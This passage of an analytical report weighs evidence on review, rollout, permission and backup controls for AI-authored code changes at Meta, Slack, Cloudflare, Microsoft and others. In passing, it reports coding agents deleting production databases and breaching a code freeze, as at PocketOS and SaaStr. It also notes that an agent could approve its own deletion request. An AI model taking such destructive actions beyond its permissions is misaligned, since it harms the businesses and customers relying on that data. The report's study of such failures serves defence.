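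The gap is weak evidence of how well AI review works, because RADAR accepts only changes that already looked safe. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause 40% of the incidents, so an unflagged change would be about one-thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged one. Sorting changes by risk would produce that difference without any review. RADAR also excludes an automated task if its changes have caused any incident in the past 60 days.

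Meta later let RADAR accept changes from the safer half instead of the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not get worse, but they give incident figures only for the whole programme, not separately for before and after. The results are reasonable evidence that a company with good risk predictions can let many routine changes skip human review without obvious harm, but poor evidence that AI review would make riskier changes safe.

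Removing human review saved time. Changes that went through RADAR had a 35% lower median review time than those that people reviewed. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%.

### Approval rules

No published before-and-after figures show whether requiring a second or more senior approval reduces incidents from AI-authored changes. Amazon has published no results for the mandatory peer review it announced, and it denies having the reported senior sign-off rule.

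The available figures come from companies that relaxed approval. Besides RADAR, Meta tried letting engineers approve some of their own AI-generated changes with help from AI tools that summarise changes and flag risky parts. Maddila and colleagues report no defects attributed to these changes, but engineers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. The paper doesn't include the number of changes approved this way. If there were only about 300, a single revert would produce the higher figure. Engineers also chose whether to join the trial, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a second person's approval works.

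*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review is no longer worth the 10% to 15% of working hours that developers at large organisations spend on it. He and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that reverts stayed flat as human review declined. But the paper does not measure either the time spent on review or its benefits for the same set of changes. It also describes AI reviews as instantaneous, although Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average. Requiring human approval could still be worthwhile for a few dangerous changes, even if it wastes time on the rest.

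### Smaller changes and clearer explanations

Smaller changes are easier to review, and DORA associates small batches with better results for teams that use AI. But no before-and-after evidence shows that limiting the size of AI-authored changes reduces incidents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines while reverts stayed flat.

Splitting a large change into small ones may not reduce the total number of faults in the code. According to Anthropic, Code Review reports an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those of fewer than 50. That is less than one issue per 100 lines in the large changes and more than one in the small ones. The benefit of splitting would have to come from reviewers noticing more of the faults or from each fault doing less damage.

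Reviewers have begun to demand more from people who submit AI-authored changes. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of respondents said they ask for things such as a human explanation of the change, disclosure of AI use or a named owner. Some also ask for smaller pull requests. These practices are self-reported, and the survey didn't measure whether these requests prevented faults.

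The evidence is slightly better for comparing code with a statement of its purpose. Maddila and colleagues built a tool in which one AI infers what a developer wanted, mainly from the conversation with the coding agent. The purpose of adding a 5-second timeout, for example, might be to stop the program from hanging when another service doesn't respond. A second AI describes what the code does without seeing the conversation, and a third scores the mismatch from 0 to 100.

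The mismatch between a change and its request fell by 5.76 points more from one version to the next among authors who saw the score than among those who didn't. The study compared 94 pairs of versions with 99, and the result was only borderline significant in one of its two statistical tests. Authors chose whether to use the interface that showed the score, so more careful authors may have been more likely to see it. Even if the effect is real, a better match with the request doesn't help when the request leaves out the rule that matters, such as never charging a customer twice.

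### Why hasn't anyone measured a fall in incidents?

A company could settle many of these questions by randomly choosing some changes for an extra check, then counting the incidents from changes with and without it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta in which only some engineers saw AI-generated fixes for review comments. The trials measured whether reviews became slower, but did not measure the effect on incidents.

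Incidents are so rare that most companies would struggle to run such a trial. Suppose that one change in 1,000 causes an incident and the extra check halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a company would need about 47,000 changes in each group. A team that ships 300 changes a month would need 26 years to fill both groups. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect enough in less than a week, although it would need more changes if it tested only low-risk ones. Smaller companies could pool their results or count a more common outcome, such as verified bug fixes.

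## Which release and permission controls limited the damage?

Some faulty changes will always pass review, but later controls can reduce how many people they affect and for how long. A fault that affects 1% of users for 10 minutes does 1/600 of the harm of the same fault affecting everyone for an hour. Slack and Meta have published figures on whether such controls reduced real outages.

Slack, the workplace messaging company, has the best evidence on rollback. According to its *Deploy Safety*, Slack's own changes triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers, so in mid-2023 it began a programme to make releases safer. The programme aimed to detect a bad release before it reached 10% of Slack's servers and to undo it automatically within 10 minutes. Customers had said that interruptions longer than 10 minutes were much more disruptive.

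At first, Slack's monitoring alerted engineers, who rolled back bad releases by hand. Customer disruption still peaked between February and April 2024. Slack introduced automatic rollback in April, and by January 2025 the hours of disruption had fallen 90% from the peak.

The timing suggests that automatic rollback helped, but 90% probably overstates its effect. Slack measured from its worst quarter, which would probably have been followed by a better one anyway. Many other safety projects were under way at the same time. The figures had improved once before, when Slack had only told its engineers about the programme. And because Slack counted hours of disruption, the result doesn't show whether it released fewer faulty changes.

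People probably wrote most of the changes in Slack's figures, which end before coding agents came into wide use. Automatic rollback should work about as well on AI-authored changes, because it responds to symptoms in the live system. But if a company releases three times as many changes, more of them will be partway through a rollout at any moment, and it will be harder to tell which one caused a rise in errors.

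### What would monitoring see in the first hour?

Suppose an online shop handles 1 million requests an hour, and a new version fails on one request in 1,000. The shop sends 1% of its traffic to the new version for an hour. Monitoring would see about 10 failures:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10

A full release would have caused 1,000 failures in the same hour. The 10 failures reveal the fault only if monitoring can distinguish them from ordinary ones, which is easy if the old version almost never fails. But if one request in 200 normally fails for unrelated reasons, such as a lost connection, there would be about 50 failures in that hour without the fault and about 60 with it. Chance alone produces 60 or more in about one hour out of 11, so an alarm set at 60 would stop many good releases.

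A smaller service may see nothing at all:

| Requests per hour | Requests to the new version | Expected failures from the fault | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

A fast rollout also makes faults harder to detect. In 10 minutes at 1% of traffic, the fault would cause fewer than two failures even in the largest service in the table. At 10% of traffic it would cause about 17, but ten times as many customers would be using the faulty version.

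These calculations assume that the fault occurs at random. If it needs a rare condition that doesn't arise during the hour, the expected number of failures is zero, however much traffic the new version receives. A one-hour trial could easily have missed Anthropic's thinking-history bug, which occurred only in sessions that had been idle and produced forgetful answers instead of errors. For any change that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before wider release, but it has not published results.

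A small early rollout can also miss faults that depend on load. Suppose the shop's new version makes ten database queries where the old one made one, and the database can handle five times its usual load. At 1% of traffic, the load rises by only 9% and every request succeeds. At 50%, the load is 5.5 times the usual level and the database fails for customers on both versions. A team that monitored the number of queries as well as errors could have stopped the rollout at 1%.

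### Faults that passed a staged rollout

Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, traces the company's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 to faulty code that checked customers' usage limits. Google had released the code region by region from 29 May, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and nobody added one during the rollout. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) describes this kind of rollout as "staging land mines across regions". On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and the code crashed in every region at once.

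Google said that a feature flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. A feature flag is a switch that turns on new behaviour for chosen customers, separately from the release of the code. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google normally switches features on for its own internal projects first, then region by region. This would have exposed the fault early only if the internal projects also had a policy of the kind that triggered it. Otherwise, the flag could have been on everywhere by 12 June with the fault still undetected.

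An emergency off switch in the code, called a "red button", shortened the outage but could not prevent it. Cybersecurity News reports that Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed the switch within 40.

Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which directs visitors to customers' websites, had a worse failure on 29 October 2025. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how incompatible settings passed every health check in a staged rollout because the checks ended too early. Each server crashed later, during a cleanup task. By then the system had saved the bad settings as its "last known good" copy, the version it would use for a rollback, so the rollback failed too.

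Microsoft made the servers finish all the risky processing before reporting success. It also added a separate process, called Food Taster, that loads new settings first and serves no customers. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 drill in which engineers supplied deliberately faulty settings. Food Taster crashed as intended, and the system stopped the update in about five seconds without affecting customer traffic. The drill is good evidence that the control works against the kind of fault the engineers anticipated, but it can't show how the control handles other kinds.

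### Settings that skipped the rollout

A staged rollout protects only the changes that go through it. Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on 5 December 2025 that affected 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. Engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned it off through a settings system that updates the whole network within seconds.

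Using a killswitch changes the live system, and it can fail like any other change. Cloudflare's engineers had often used theirs safely to disable misbehaving rules, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule before. Doing so triggered an error that had been in the code for years.

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, also after a settings file spread instantly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to release settings the way the company already released software. Each team chooses measurements that indicate success or failure. A release goes first to Cloudflare's employees, then to non-paying customers and then to growing shares of everyone else. If the measurements indicate failure at any stage, the system automatically returns to the previous version.

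By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone to do this. The company says the completed work would have avoided both outages. That is plausible, since each fault caused visible errors almost immediately, but Cloudflare has not published incident figures from before and after. Slack takes a similar approach to its server settings. InfoQ (2026) reports that one group of live servers receives each update first, and the others follow only if it succeeds.

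None of these companies attributed its outage to AI. The lesson about settings still applies to AI-authored changes, because an agent may take the quickest route to production, which is often the one with the fewest checks.

### Can a risk score replace a code freeze?

Many companies stop most releases during busy periods such as Christmas. These freezes prevent outages but also block harmless changes. Meta instead predicts how likely each change is to cause an outage and holds back only the riskiest ones.

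Mockus, Abreu and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which changes to hold back, using past changes, in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (2025). Each method in the table would have held back 27.3% of changes. The random baseline follows the reasoning in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (2025) that blocking a random share of changes catches, on average, the same share of severe faults.

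| How to choose the changes | Share of outages caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 27.3% |
| Changes to files that experts consider sensitive | 38% |
| A model of how risky each file is | 56% |
| A model of how risky the whole change is | 60.8% |

In the winter of 2023, Meta used the last of these models to hold back 16% of changes, though developers could still release some of them by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, Meta released 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages, so outages per released change fell by about two-thirds.

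The model probably doesn't explain the whole fall in outages. If it had caught 60.8% of outages while holding back only 16% of changes, and Meta had held back nothing the winter before, outages per released change would have fallen by only about 53%. Both assumptions favour the model. Other improvements, or an unusually bad previous winter, may explain the rest. Mockus and colleagues also had no comparison group, but a fall in real outages is still much better evidence than a prediction score.

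During a major event in 2024, a later version of the score allowed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked. Meta (2025) reports "minimal production impact" but gives no outage count.

These results come mostly from human-written changes, so they may only partly apply to AI-authored ones. The model relied most on earlier outages in the same code, the number of files changed and the number of reviewers. The first two should remain useful whoever writes the code. Changes with more reviewers were riskier, probably because engineers ask for extra reviews when a change worries them. A dangerous change from an agent may get only one quick approval, so a model that relies on the number of reviewers could rate it as safe. A company would need to retrain the model on AI-authored changes and check its predictions again.

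Amazon's Prime Video has tried a method that avoids this problem. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes models that predict risk from the change itself, without using information about the developer. The best model identified 83% of risky changes on average. Code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines changed, which is encouraging because agents often write large but simple changes. The study did not measure whether Prime Video had fewer outages.

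Meta uses simpler limits alongside risk scores in RADAR, the system that merges some AI-authored changes without human review. Adams and colleagues describe a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 changes for each automated task and a list of tasks that can never merge their own changes. Approved changes wait for a set time before merging so that a person can still reject them. A cap is useful because an agent can repeat one mistake across hundreds of files before anyone notices, but Meta has not measured the cap's effect separately.

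### What can the agent delete?

Staged rollout doesn't help when an agent runs a destructive command directly on a live system. Protection then has to come from the agent's credentials (the passwords, tokens and roles that determine which commands will work) and from the system that receives the command.

Narrow credentials are more reliable than instructions because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. Read-only access to the live data would have enforced SaaStr's code freeze, for example. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway introduced a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and user-approved access, so that fewer powerful tokens are stored in files where an agent could find them.

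Some jobs require the power to delete, such as removing duplicate servers at DataTalks.Club. A confirmation step can help there if it shows the person what the deletion would affect. The request that deleted PocketOS's data, reproduced in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), identified the volume only by a long code, so someone asked to approve it would have learned very little. "Delete the production database, last used four seconds ago?" would be more informative. The answer also has to come from a person, through a route the agent can't use, because otherwise the agent could approve its own request.

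Deletion protection either blocks a deletion until someone turns the protection off or keeps the deleted item for a while. Railway now keeps volumes for 48 hours after a program deletes them, as it already did when people deleted them through its website. It also delays the deletion of backups. These changes would probably have made PocketOS's recovery much faster, because the volume would still have existed.

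The delay doesn't cover every kind of deletion. In a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data asked for the same help as PocketOS. Railway replied that the cases were very different. PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway's safeguards cover. This customer's volume was intact, but a command inside the database had deleted its contents. Such a command looks like ordinary use to the hosting company.

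A limit on the speed of deletion could cover some of these cases. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a cleanup program that was supposed to remove a few blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted. The program was part of Cloudflare's work to make changes safer, but it left out a value in its request, so the system returned every customer's blocks and the program began deleting them all. Because it deleted them gradually, an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when about 25% were gone. Full restoration took until more than six hours after the outage began, because stopping the program didn't bring back the deleted settings. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that would halt any process that deletes too much too quickly.

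Backups are the last protection, and in the deletion incidents they have the clearest record of limiting damage. DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and SaaStr all recovered their data from copies or earlier versions that the agent had not destroyed. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the customer didn't know the surviving copy existed, so the recovery depended partly on luck. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux had no backups switched on and mistakenly believed they required a more expensive plan. Railway refused to restore the data, saying that an agent's actions on a user's behalf count as the user's own.

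A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't be used to delete it. The simplest arrangement is to keep the backup in a separate account that the agent never uses. Someone also has to try restoring the data from time to time, since a backup job can fail for weeks without anyone noticing, as Wu's did. Even a good backup lacks whatever changed after it was made, so a shop that backs up at midnight and loses its database at noon loses half a day of orders.

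### When a security patch can't wait

A slow rollout leaves some systems exposed for longer. This matters more now that AI finds security flaws quickly, because attackers can use similar tools to find and exploit the same flaws. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds flaws "at machine speed" while the safeguards in testing and deployment are "stuck at human speed". Rushed patches may have contributed to some of the November 2026 bank outages.

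The right speed depends on the flaw. Suppose that one rushed patch in 200 causes an outage costing $1 million, and that a staged rollout would avoid 80% of that cost. Staging then saves $4,000 per patch on average. Suppose also that an attack through the unpatched hole would cost $5 million:

| Chance of an attack per hour | Cost of each hour's delay | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | 8 hours |
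| 1 in 100 | $50,000 | About 5 minutes |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why one rule for all patches would be a mistake. The fix for a flaw that a company's own AI found in private code can usually wait for a staged rollout, but a flaw that attackers are already using may justify an almost immediate release.

Cloudflare's response to the React flaw supports both fast and gradual releases. Two days before the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) announced a firewall rule that automatically protected all customers whose traffic passed through its firewall, including those on free plans. It still urged them to update React at once. A temporary shield like this can allow time for a more careful rollout of the full repair. Turning off a testing tool caused the outage, while engineers were releasing the protection itself gradually. Turning the tool off slowly would not have left any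 customer more exposed. Cloudflare later wrote that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

A staged rollout can also be fairly quick. Before its October 2025 outages, Azure Front Door delivered customers' settings worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes. Microsoft's new safeguards increased the delivery time to about 45 minutes, and by March 2026 Tiwari and colleagues had reduced it to about 20. For most patches, a 20-minute delay is acceptable because it provides a chance to stop a bad one.

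Holding updates back for longer creates a different risk, because they can all arrive together when the pause ends. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident that ended on 1 October 2026, in which paused operating-system updates resumed on many network gateways at once instead of in stages. Engineers tried the rollback in one region before extending it to the others, and finished in an hour.
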